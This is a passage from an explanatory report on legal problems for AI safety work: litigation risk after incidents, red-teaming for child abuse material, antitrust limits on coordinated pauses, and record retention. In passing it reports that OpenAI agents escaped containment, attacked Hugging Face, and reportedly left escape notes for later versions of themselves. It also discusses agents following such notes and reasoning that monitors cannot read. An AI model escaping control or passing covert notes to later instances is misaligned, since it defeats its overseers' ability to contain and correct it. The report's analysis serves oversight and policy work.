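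Legal advice could explain these omissions, but so could the risk of helping criminals by publishing working attack code, or a wish to keep the test setup a trade secret. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may not have thought the prompt mattered for security, and the company didn't respond to her question about it. Legal caution doesn't explain the missing messages well, because OpenAI staff had already shown some of them at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, two days after the states' letter. OpenAI also gave about 1,300 agent transcripts to the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research for an analysis published the same day as OpenAI's own report.

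Readers can't tell from a published report how OpenAI's lawyers affected the investigation. The lawyers might have approved every page without changes, or they might have removed a list of recommendations that OpenAI had rejected. OpenAI did describe improvements it had already made to its monitoring and containment, but describing completed improvements is legally safer than recording advice the company rejected.

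### How far the cybersecurity findings apply to labs

A lab has stronger reasons than a bank to find out what went wrong. Capital One can improve its security without understanding much about the attacker, but a lab whose agents escape has to understand the model, because the model is its product. Its own researchers will usually do much of the investigation, and they need to share results to retrain the model and redesign its tests. A lawyer who limited the findings to a few executives would slow down the company's main business.

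Some of the pressure in cybersecurity also comes from how insurers pay for breach work. They send many cases to specialist law firms, which handle thousands of incidents by the same routine. Schwarcz and colleagues found more flexibility among expensive firms that handle fewer cases for long-term clients, and a large AI lab is more likely to hire one of those. Insurance for AI agents is still developing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims, which would give companies a financial reason to document incidents. Cyber insurers have mostly been reluctant to insist on seeing reports, partly because they fear losing customers.

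Many AI researchers also expect to publish, and a lab that wants to look trustworthy has some reason to explain its failures. But these incentives offer limited protection. Meta also employed researchers to study harm, and its lawyers still advised them to remove findings. A lab can publish a lot about its models without disclosing the decisions that led to a particular accident, which are usually what a plaintiff wants.

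Schwarcz and colleagues found little evidence that companies do less security work before a breach for fear of creating documents that could be used against them in court. Most interviewees thought preventing an attack mattered much more than avoiding a bad document. Lawyers did soften the language of some assessments, and one who received a terrible report told the security firm to leave it as a draft. If AI labs behave similarly, most routine testing will probably continue, though with blander write-ups, and legal concerns will have a larger effect after a serious incident, when somebody is likely to sue.

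A lab facing several lawsuits, though, may no longer have a quiet period before litigation. The four Meta documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, after the federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health had begun, and they concerned continuing research rather than a single accident. OpenAI is now in a similar position. An ordinary test of how ChatGPT responds to violent users, for instance, could become evidence in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

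The cybersecurity findings therefore apply best to serious incidents with an identifiable victim, and to any research on a subject that is already in court. They reveal little about how often labs suppress findings, since even the privilege study couldn't measure that for breaches. OpenAI's August report shows that a threat of litigation doesn't always stop a lab from publishing a detailed account, but OpenAI wrote it before any state had sued over the attack. California's complaint has since used OpenAI's later safety publications against it, so the next serious incident will be a harder test of whether the company still publishes a detailed account under legal threat.

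## When does a safety measure itself risk breaking the law?

In the cases so far, the safety work was legal, but someone could later use the records in court against the lab. Some safety work may itself be illegal. A tester who gets a model to produce a sexual image of a child may have committed a federal crime, even if she was trying to stop the model from doing it again. Labs that agree with each other to slow down dangerous research may break antitrust law, which protects competition.

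### Testing for child sexual abuse material

Offenders use generative models to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Many of the images come from open-source models whose training data included pictures of real abuse, but models sold to the general public may produce them too, as Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. A developer can check its safeguards most directly by attacking them as an offender would.

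US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce, possess or distribute child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated images that look like photographs of real children. It has no general exception for research. Prosecutors don't have to prove a bad motive, so a tester who deliberately gets a model to generate such an image has legally done much the same thing as an offender. Congress created a defence to possession for people who have fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. That defence suits someone who comes across an image by accident, but it is little help to a team that runs thousands of prompts to find the ones that produce such images.

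The law isn't entirely settled. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on computer-generated images, so the Constitution may protect some wholly synthetic ones. Few companies would want to risk prosecution to find out which images are protected.

When a lab tests whether its model will produce illegal images, the legal risk is greatest if the test finds a flaw, because the lab then has an illegal image on its servers. The lab needs to find such flaws to fix them, but it may commit a crime by doing so. If the model refuses every request, the test produces no illegal images.

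Labs therefore mostly test indirectly. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) recommends testing with lawful proxies, which are content and scenarios close enough to the illegal ones to be informative. The coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, concedes that legal constraints limit what testing can reveal.

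One indirect approach is to look at what a model has learned. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child protection technology, suggests that a model that can depict both children and nude adults can also combine the two. A developer might try to prevent this by removing one subject from the training data, but that may not be enough. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that her team had filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children and could still get the model to produce a child wearing glasses. The result is preliminary and the combination was harmless, but it suggests that filtering data doesn't prove a model is safe. Proxies are also limited, because they can show that a model has the necessary abilities but not whether its safeguards would stop a determined offender from using them.

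Thorn can't handle the illegal material, so its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners authorised to do so. One of the engineers, David Rust-Smith, said Thorn would do more of this testing if it knew which parts were legally risky. Some labs do test for these risks. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but didn't explain how.

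Even an indirect test can produce an illegal image by accident. A company must then report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the clearing house for such reports in the United States. The Technology Coalition has written a reporting template for disclosing that the image came from a test, so that investigators don't look for an ordinary suspect or victim. The coalition also warns against judging a company by how many harmful outputs it finds. Finding 500 in 1,000 attempts is a rate of 50%, while finding 500 in 10 million is a rate of 0.005%.

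### Proposals to protect testers

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor that would let AI companies red-team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She told Mithani that testers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders face no such limit. She points to the REPORT Act of 2024 as a model. The Senate unanimously passed that short law, which governs how long companies must keep reports of abuse material.

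Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing, but the exception can't protect a tester from federal prosecution and doesn't bind other states. By August 2025, 45 states had passed laws covering AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to a count cited in OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). A lab with testers in one state and servers in another could have to comply with both states' laws as well as federal law.

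In that document, published in April 2026, OpenAI asks every state to protect good-faith efforts to detect and report abuse material, including safety research and red teaming. It also asks the federal government to provide clear protection for testing image models. The protection would not cover negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct.

OpenAI also wants states to make it clearly illegal to try to create CSAM by prompting a model, even if the model refuses. This would help police catch offenders before they succeed. But if a state passed such a law without a safe harbor, a tester might be liable even when the model passed the test.

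Congress does not appear to have created a federal safe harbor. OpenAI was still asking for one in April, and in July the Technology Coalition was still urging policymakers to make robust testing legally possible. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would encourage developers to screen training data for CSAM, but it doesn't address testing finished models.

The Justice Department could act sooner by stating in a public "comfort letter" that it won't prosecute responsible testers. In 2022 it similarly told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. However, a later administration could withdraw the letter. A tester who had relied on it would have a fair defence, but she would depend on that defence for the rest of her life because most federal CSAM offences have no time limit for prosecution. Pfefferkorn sees the same weakness in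 an executive order. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn thinks this would not scale.

In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. Testers would then know before starting whether the law protected them, whereas under a good-faith rule like OpenAI's, they might have to persuade a prosecutor afterwards that they hadn't been negligent.

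### Could a safe harbor protect the wrong people?

An offender could abuse a legal exception for safety testing by posing as a tester to escape prosecution. Pfefferkorn proposes limiting the exception to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. This would make the exception harder to abuse but would leave out independent researchers, who already have trouble getting legal access to models.

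Protected testers could also be careless, and an illegal image might leak, possibly one that shows a recognisable child. A safe harbor would therefore need conditions on who sees the images and how the lab stores or destroys them. It is difficult to make these conditions strict enough to prevent leaks but simple enough that labs don't go back to proxies.

A safe harbor also faces political resistance in Congress, where Pfefferkorn has heard the objection that it would help big technology companies when they ought to be punished. Legislators could pass a narrow protection for testing without reducing a company's liability for what its released product does.

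People on both sides of the argument can cite Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. In a New York Times op-ed quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn wrote that xAI could and should do more to prevent this, but that current law "frightens companies" away from rigorous testing.

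Pixel Envy agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI was much interested in a safer model, since the company promotes Grok as "unfiltered". Legal risk can't explain the whole failure, because many of the images showed adults, and xAI could have lawfully tested whether Grok would put a consenting adult employee in a bikini. The company also tightened Grok's restrictions in January, after the public outcry, even though the law on testing hadn't changed. Pfefferkorn's argument is stronger for the images of children, because a lab can't directly test its safeguards against them without risking a crime.

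### Why antitrust law limits safety agreements

A lab can reduce some dangers by changing its own models, but others come from the race between labs, and a lab that slows down alone may fall behind. Labs could agree to slow down together, but section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) examines this problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

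Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without considering any justification. Price-fixing is the best-known example. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se too, because competitors who produce less can generally charge more.

A lab can defend an agreement under the rule of reason with evidence that it helped customers, but under the per se rule the plaintiffs mainly have to prove that the agreement existed and harmed them. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose 20 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an agreed slowdown made each subscription worth $1 a month less. The loss over a year would be $240 million, and the damages would be $720 million. Each company in the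 agreement can be liable for the full amount.

Even under the rule of reason, a lab may not be able to argue that the agreement made the world safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended an ethics rule that stopped its members from competing on price. It argued that engineers who bid low would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a court applying the rule of reason can consider only how an agreement affects competition. The Court therefore didn't decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous.

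Labs can still make safety arguments if they connect them to competition. Customers can't easily tell which model is safe, so a shared test might help them compare products and make developers compete on safety. That is a much better argument in court than saying competition itself is too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might also be more sympathetic to a closely monitored pause, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the labs. He doubts that many general counsels would want to spend years in court testing this.

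### Four kinds of cooperation, from least to most risky

Sharing information about threats carries the least legal risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models by training on the models' outputs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Each company still decides for itself what to build and sell. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk increases if companies also exchange prices or launch dates, or agree to cut off the same customer. Omeed Assefi, then the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, declined to comment specifically on the labs' arrangement,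 according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

Shared test standards are somewhat riskier, because established companies can write a standard that keeps rivals out. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to their conduct. AI labs could do something similar by agreeing on a test that only a company with thousands of spare chips could run. A standard that any developer can use and that leaves each company free to release its models is much easier to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only after releasing them. A March 2026 article in Lawfare suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, though a wish to protect trade secrets could also explain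 it.

Joint limits on models that humans can't monitor are harder to classify. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Some possible designs would do more of this reasoning in a form nobody can read. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had been working on limits several companies would accept. Balesni was coordinating commitments to stop models from becoming less monitorable.

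Such a commitment resembles a safety standard, since each lab could still train as many models as it liked. But if the unreadable design were cheaper or more capable, the labs would be agreeing not to offer customers a better product. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The carmakers' agreement held back a technology that would have reduced harm, whereas the labs want to hold back one that might increase it. This difference could help the labs under EU law, which allows some restrictive agreements if they are indispensable to a technical or economic benefit that consumers share. In the United States, the labs would first have to deal with the *Professional Engineers* ruling.

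A joint pause carries the most risk, because it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies the others.
3. The other developers pause work on similar models.
4. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

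The legal risk of a pause depends on how firmly the labs commit to it. If each lab decides independently whether to pause, there is no agreement for a court to punish, but little reason to expect the others to follow. If each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work. A formal agreement among the labs risks being illegal per se. Commitment, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had agreed to it.

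### The calls for pacing in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry slow down. He writes that AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet. He wants companies to make sure they have enough time to align and safeguard their models, without halting training.

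Amodei's plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would get employee-like access to each lab, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination in the second step is "legally challenging" and would need government support.

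Other people at the leading labs had similar views. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably to Amodei's essay, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. But an agreement among American labs might not achieve much by itself. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* warns that if only American developers paused, Chinese ones would catch up and eventually overtake them.

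On 18 September, within a week of the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow improvements to competing products, which would harm paying subscribers. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

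The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct might be illegal. An executive who publicly asks whether a safety plan is legal can help someone sue over it, just as the red-teamer's warning in the earlier example helped prove knowledge.

To win, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs can't get past the early stages of an antitrust case by showing only that competitors behaved alike. Lehane's statement is the best evidence of an agreement because it confirms that three of the companies were working together, but they could have been discussing tests and security without agreeing to slow anything down. The evidence against SpaceXAI looks weaker still, since Musk could approve of the essay without agreeing to do what it proposed. The plaintiffs don't allege that the companies' safety concerns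 are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they don't need to.

### How officials have responded

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

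Outside critics are suspicious too. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit on progress could help the leading company stay ahead. This is a good reason to distrust a pause that the labs design for themselves, but it doesn't show that a pause is unnecessary, because a rule that benefits a company can also make people safer.

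Enforcers have not ruled out every form of cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official said in September that they needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. The Justice Department and the FTC had opened a public inquiry on 23 February into possible new guidance on collaboration between competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Felstead says several submissions asked for AI safety work to be protected. The agencies do not appear to have issued guidance on it since.

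*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that at the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company can adopt all of these measures without agreeing to anything with its competitors. If the companies agreed with each other to limit development, the president's support would not be enough to protect them from antitrust liability. In 1940, the Supreme Court held oil companies liable for fixing prices even though they argued that federal officials had known about their programme and gone along with it.

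### What a letter could fix

A lab that wants to cooperate with a competitor can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the proposed arrangement. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but thought such guidance would help. One worried that a safety exception would invite companies to justify other anticompetitive agreements with whatever social goals were popular at the time.

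These letters don't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so a favourable letter would not have prevented the consumers from filing *Buist*. For some projects, labs can get more protection from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If they notify the government of a qualifying joint research venture or standards project, courts must apply the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. The act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what the members research outside the venture, so it would not help with a pause. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate over a waiver suggests.

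Threat sharing and open test standards are probably legal already if the labs design them carefully, and a letter from the Justice Department could reassure lawyers who still advise against them. Some indirect tests for CSAM are probably legal too, and a letter could reassure Thorn's engineers, who hold back because they don't know which parts are legally risky. A letter could be most useful for limits on unmonitorable models, because nobody knows how a court would treat such limits. The department could say, for example, that it wouldn't challenge a limit that expires after a year, is open to every developer, and leaves prices and release dates to each company.

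A letter can make prosecution for deliberately producing CSAM in a test less likely, but it can't make the act legal. Lasting protection would require Congress and the states to change their laws. A binding joint pause also needs legislation. Felstead points out that if Congress required developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Labs can lobby for such a law together, because antitrust law generally doesn't punish companies for jointly petitioning the government. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

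## Which records must be kept and which deleted?

A lab may keep an illegal image from a test only long enough to report it and preserve the evidence. Once somebody threatens to sue, the lab must stop deleting anything relevant to the dispute. Most safety records fall between these extremes, so the lab has to decide how long to keep them. Its engineers may never find out what went wrong if it deletes a log too early, but keeping everything means accumulating personal data, working attack methods and evidence against itself.

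### What safety teams use records for

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so engineers can't reproduce a failure from a screenshot. They need the whole conversation, the exact version of the model, its instructions and settings, and the tools it could use. With these, they can run the test a few hundred times, apply a fix and run the test again. They also need old transcripts to compare models over time. If a team kept only last year's scores, it can't tell whether the new model behaves better or whether the graders have become more lenient.

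Other uses depend on how long the records are kept. An attacker can spread a plan over many sessions that each look harmless, and nobody will see the pattern unless the records of earlier sessions still exist. Some incidents are also discovered late. If OpenAI had deleted its agents' logs after 30 days, it would have lost the ones from May before it learned in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Investigators would then have struggled to work out how the escapes began.

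### Legal reasons to keep and to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose, and California has a similar rule. Neither sets a fixed period, so a lab has to justify its own limit. "Safety research" is a weak justification for keeping a billion private chats indefinitely, but a much better one for keeping 1,200 failed tests for three years. People can also ask a company to delete their data, though both laws have exceptions, including some for legal claims.

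A legal hold overrides the lab's usual deletion dates only while the dispute lasts. US federal law requires a company that reports child sexual abuse material to preserve the contents of the report for a year. Export controls can restrict other dangerous outputs, such as some technical data about weapons, and can limit which of the lab's employees see them.

AI law adds duties to keep records. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed, sets two main retention periods. Developers keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years from the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later. They keep descriptions of a model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The drafters wanted companies to start collecting information before anything goes wrong,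 because by the time a company learns of an incident the information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". Under California's SB 53, which requires less, a developer that redacts a document it must publish has to keep the unredacted information for five years.

The ten-year rule covers a detailed description of each evaluation and its results, but not the raw transcripts. A lab could delete every conversation in which its model misbehaved and still comply, although nobody could then check the description against the evidence. The ten-year period starts only when the model goes on the market, so it might never have started for the unreleased research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

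| Record | Safety reason to keep | Legal reason to keep | Reason to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team transcripts | Reproduce failures and check fixes | Support for evaluation records kept 10 years under the EU code; legal holds | Attack methods could leak; may contain personal data |
| User conversations | Detect misuse spread over many sessions | Legal holds | Privacy law, users' requests, contracts |
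| Agent logs | Reconstruct an incident found late | Incident records kept 5 years under the EU code; legal holds | May contain passwords, customers' files or instructions that another agent could follow |
| Illegal outputs | Show which safeguard failed | US duty to preserve reported abuse material for a year | Possession can be a crime |
| Incident files | Find causes and compare incidents | 5 years under the EU code; legal holds | Personal details of victims and staff |

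### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations filed similar suits. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered the company on 13 May to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. In January she had refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but had asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still hadn't said it would do this without an order.

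According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and most businesses that used OpenAI's API. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or businesses whose contracts promised zero data retention. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. Under the order, it kept them in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI therefore stored these chats for months, but its misuse investigators couldn't use them.

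The parties later negotiated an end to the order. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and it had to continue preserving logs from certain accounts. For four months, the American order had conflicted with European users' right to deletion. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so OpenAI would probably have had to rely on the exception for legal claims.

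The two sides then disputed how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The news organisations had asked for 120 million and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI (2025) then asked the court to let the parties discuss narrowing the sample to relevant conversations. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and postponed a decision on sanctions.

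OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 1,000 per conversation. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. A safety team that anonymises its logs can also remove too much. If software removes every name, address and web link, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a user was asking about his own server or somebody else's.

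In July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it deleted billions of conversations, some of them after the May 2025 order. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't search its logs for their articles when its staff already had tools for doing so. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. The allegation about searching matters because a company that can search its logs can offer to preserve only the relevant ones. If the company says it can't, the judge has to choose between preserving everything and losing evidence.

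The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations, about 5% of the sample, because it had deleted the ones originally chosen. The replacements may differ from the originals, since people don't delete chats at random. Someone who asked for help with a fraud has more reason to delete the conversation than someone who asked for a soup recipe. A safety team that measures misuse from the surviving chats will therefore probably underestimate it.

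### What zero-retention contracts give up

The preservation order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want such contracts because they have promised confidentiality to their own clients. The contracts have at least one exception. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review and reporting.

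Under zero retention, a provider can still check each request before discarding it. Suppose a filter blocks 99.5% of attempts to get attack code, and an attacker submits 400 slightly different versions of the same request. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has about an 87% chance of getting at least one through. A filter with no memory treats the 400th attempt like the first. The provider could catch this attacker by counting blocked requests on each account, without storing any text. But counting wouldn't help if the attacker used 400 accounts, or if no single request looked bad enough to block.

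Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example of the second problem that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A user might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could come from an employee defending the network. Together they look more like preparation for a break-in. A security tester might ask the same questions, though, so somebody may still have to read them in context.

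Anthropic responded by ending zero retention for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026, it required business customers with zero-retention arrangements to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted to use these models, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Anthropic said in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the policy would be unpopular and posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it announced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across conversations stored under the customer's control. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but can't read the conversations.

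Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers store logs in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software scans them and alerts the customer's staff. Until the system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on two of its models, temporarily accepting the detection gap it had warned about. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reports that enterprise customers gained the option in late November to keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

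These systems should work well when a thief uses a customer's stolen password, because the customer wants to catch the thief. They work less well when the customer is the attacker, because it controls the evidence and can refuse to share it. They also don't eliminate the copy. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) distinguishes where a copy is stored from whether it exists. A law firm that keeps 30 days of logs on its own servers may have to produce them in its own lawsuits. Thirty days is also too short to expose an attacker who waits two months between steps.

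### Notes that agents leave for later agents

In August, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 others asked OpenAI to preserve the escape notes that an agent had reportedly left for later versions of itself, and records of everything the company had done in response. OpenAI told Business Insider that it took the officials' questions seriously and would give them a technical report, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*.

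A court would want the original notes rather than an edited summary because their exact wording matters. Agents often leave each other messages in ordinary work, and "use the other server, this one blocks downloads" could be an escape plan or a tip about a broken machine. The surrounding logs would help settle which it was. The date and location of each note could also show when OpenAI's staff had a chance to find it.

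An engineer, however, has good reason to remove the notes from any system that agents can reach. An agent looking for a way to finish its task could find and follow them. If the notes entered the training data, a later model might learn the method without ever seeing the file. Developers can reduce this second risk by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that training software uses to identify and exclude a document. But this works only if every training team uses the filter, and it doesn't stop an agent from reading the file.

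A sealed archive can satisfy both the court and the engineers. Before removing the notes, the lab makes an exact copy of them and the surrounding logs, with timestamps and file locations. It calculates a cryptographic hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, then stores the copy on encrypted media that no model, agent or training system can reach. Only then does it remove the notes from its working systems. American evidence rules let a party authenticate a digital copy by having a qualified person certify that its hash matches the original's. If a lawsuit is already likely, the lab's lawyers should tell the other side before the engineers clean up, because it may want a copy of the whole machine.

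Complete isolation also creates a problem for researchers who want to build a monitor for such notes, because they need real examples to test it on. They could run the tests on a disconnected computer and destroy the working copy afterwards, but a monitor trained on the notes would retain some of their content, so the lab would have to restrict access to the monitor as well.

### A retention schedule for a red-team project

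Suppose a lab finishes an eight-week red-team project on 1 March 2027 and releases the model on 1 May. The testers have produced 50,000 transcripts, of which 1,200 show a failure. One test accidentally produced an apparently illegal image, which the lab reported on 10 February. The lab could divide the material as follows:

| Store | Contents | Who can open it | Deletion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working store | 47,800 transcripts with no known failure | Red team | 1 August 2027 |
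| Failure store | 1,200 failures, a random sample of 1,000 other transcripts, the test code and the model version | Red team and the engineers fixing the failures | 1 May 2030 |
| Evaluation file | Methods, results and fixes, without personal data | Safety and legal staff | 1 May 2037 |
| Sealed archive | Working attack code and notes that could help an agent escape | Two named people acting together | 1 May 2030 |
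| Restricted store | The reported image and the contents of the report | One trained specialist | 10 February 2028 |

The lab keeps the working store for three months after release so that engineers can look up similar cases when the first users report problems. After that, they can search the random sample. If they discover a new kind of failure that affected 1% of the ordinary transcripts, the sample should contain about 10 examples. If it affected one transcript in 10,000, the sample will probably contain none, and the lab will have deleted the four or five examples it once had. The lab accepts that loss so that it doesn't have to protect 47,800 more transcripts for three years.

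In the failure store, the lab replaces each real name with a consistent label, such as "Person A", so that engineers can still follow the conversation. The lab keeps the evaluation file for ten years from release to meet the EU code. If an agent had escaped during the project, the lab would also open an incident file. It would have to keep a report finished on 1 June 2027 until at least 1 June 2032, even if the escape happened in February.

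The lab could model its access log on what Anthropic promises its business customers. Only approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, their software prevents copying or downloading, and they can't alter the record of what they opened. The red team would need looser rules for its working store, since it has to copy prompts into new tests, but the lab should still record who opened each file and why. The lab should keep the access log a year longer than the data, in case somebody discovers a leak after the deletion date.

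Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product. The lab could use them in a procedure for legal holds:

1. Anyone who hears of a likely lawsuit or investigation tells the legal department the same day.
2. A lawyer specifies which projects, dates and stores the hold covers. Within 24 hours, an engineer pauses deletion there and confirms it in writing.
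3. The lab copies the relevant records, with their hashes, into a separate hold store. Once a second engineer has checked the copies, the originals can expire on their normal dates. The illegal image stays in the restricted store, and the lawyers agree with the authorities what happens to it.
4. If a user asks for deletion during the hold, the lab removes the conversation from its working systems and tells the user that it must keep a locked copy for the lawsuit.
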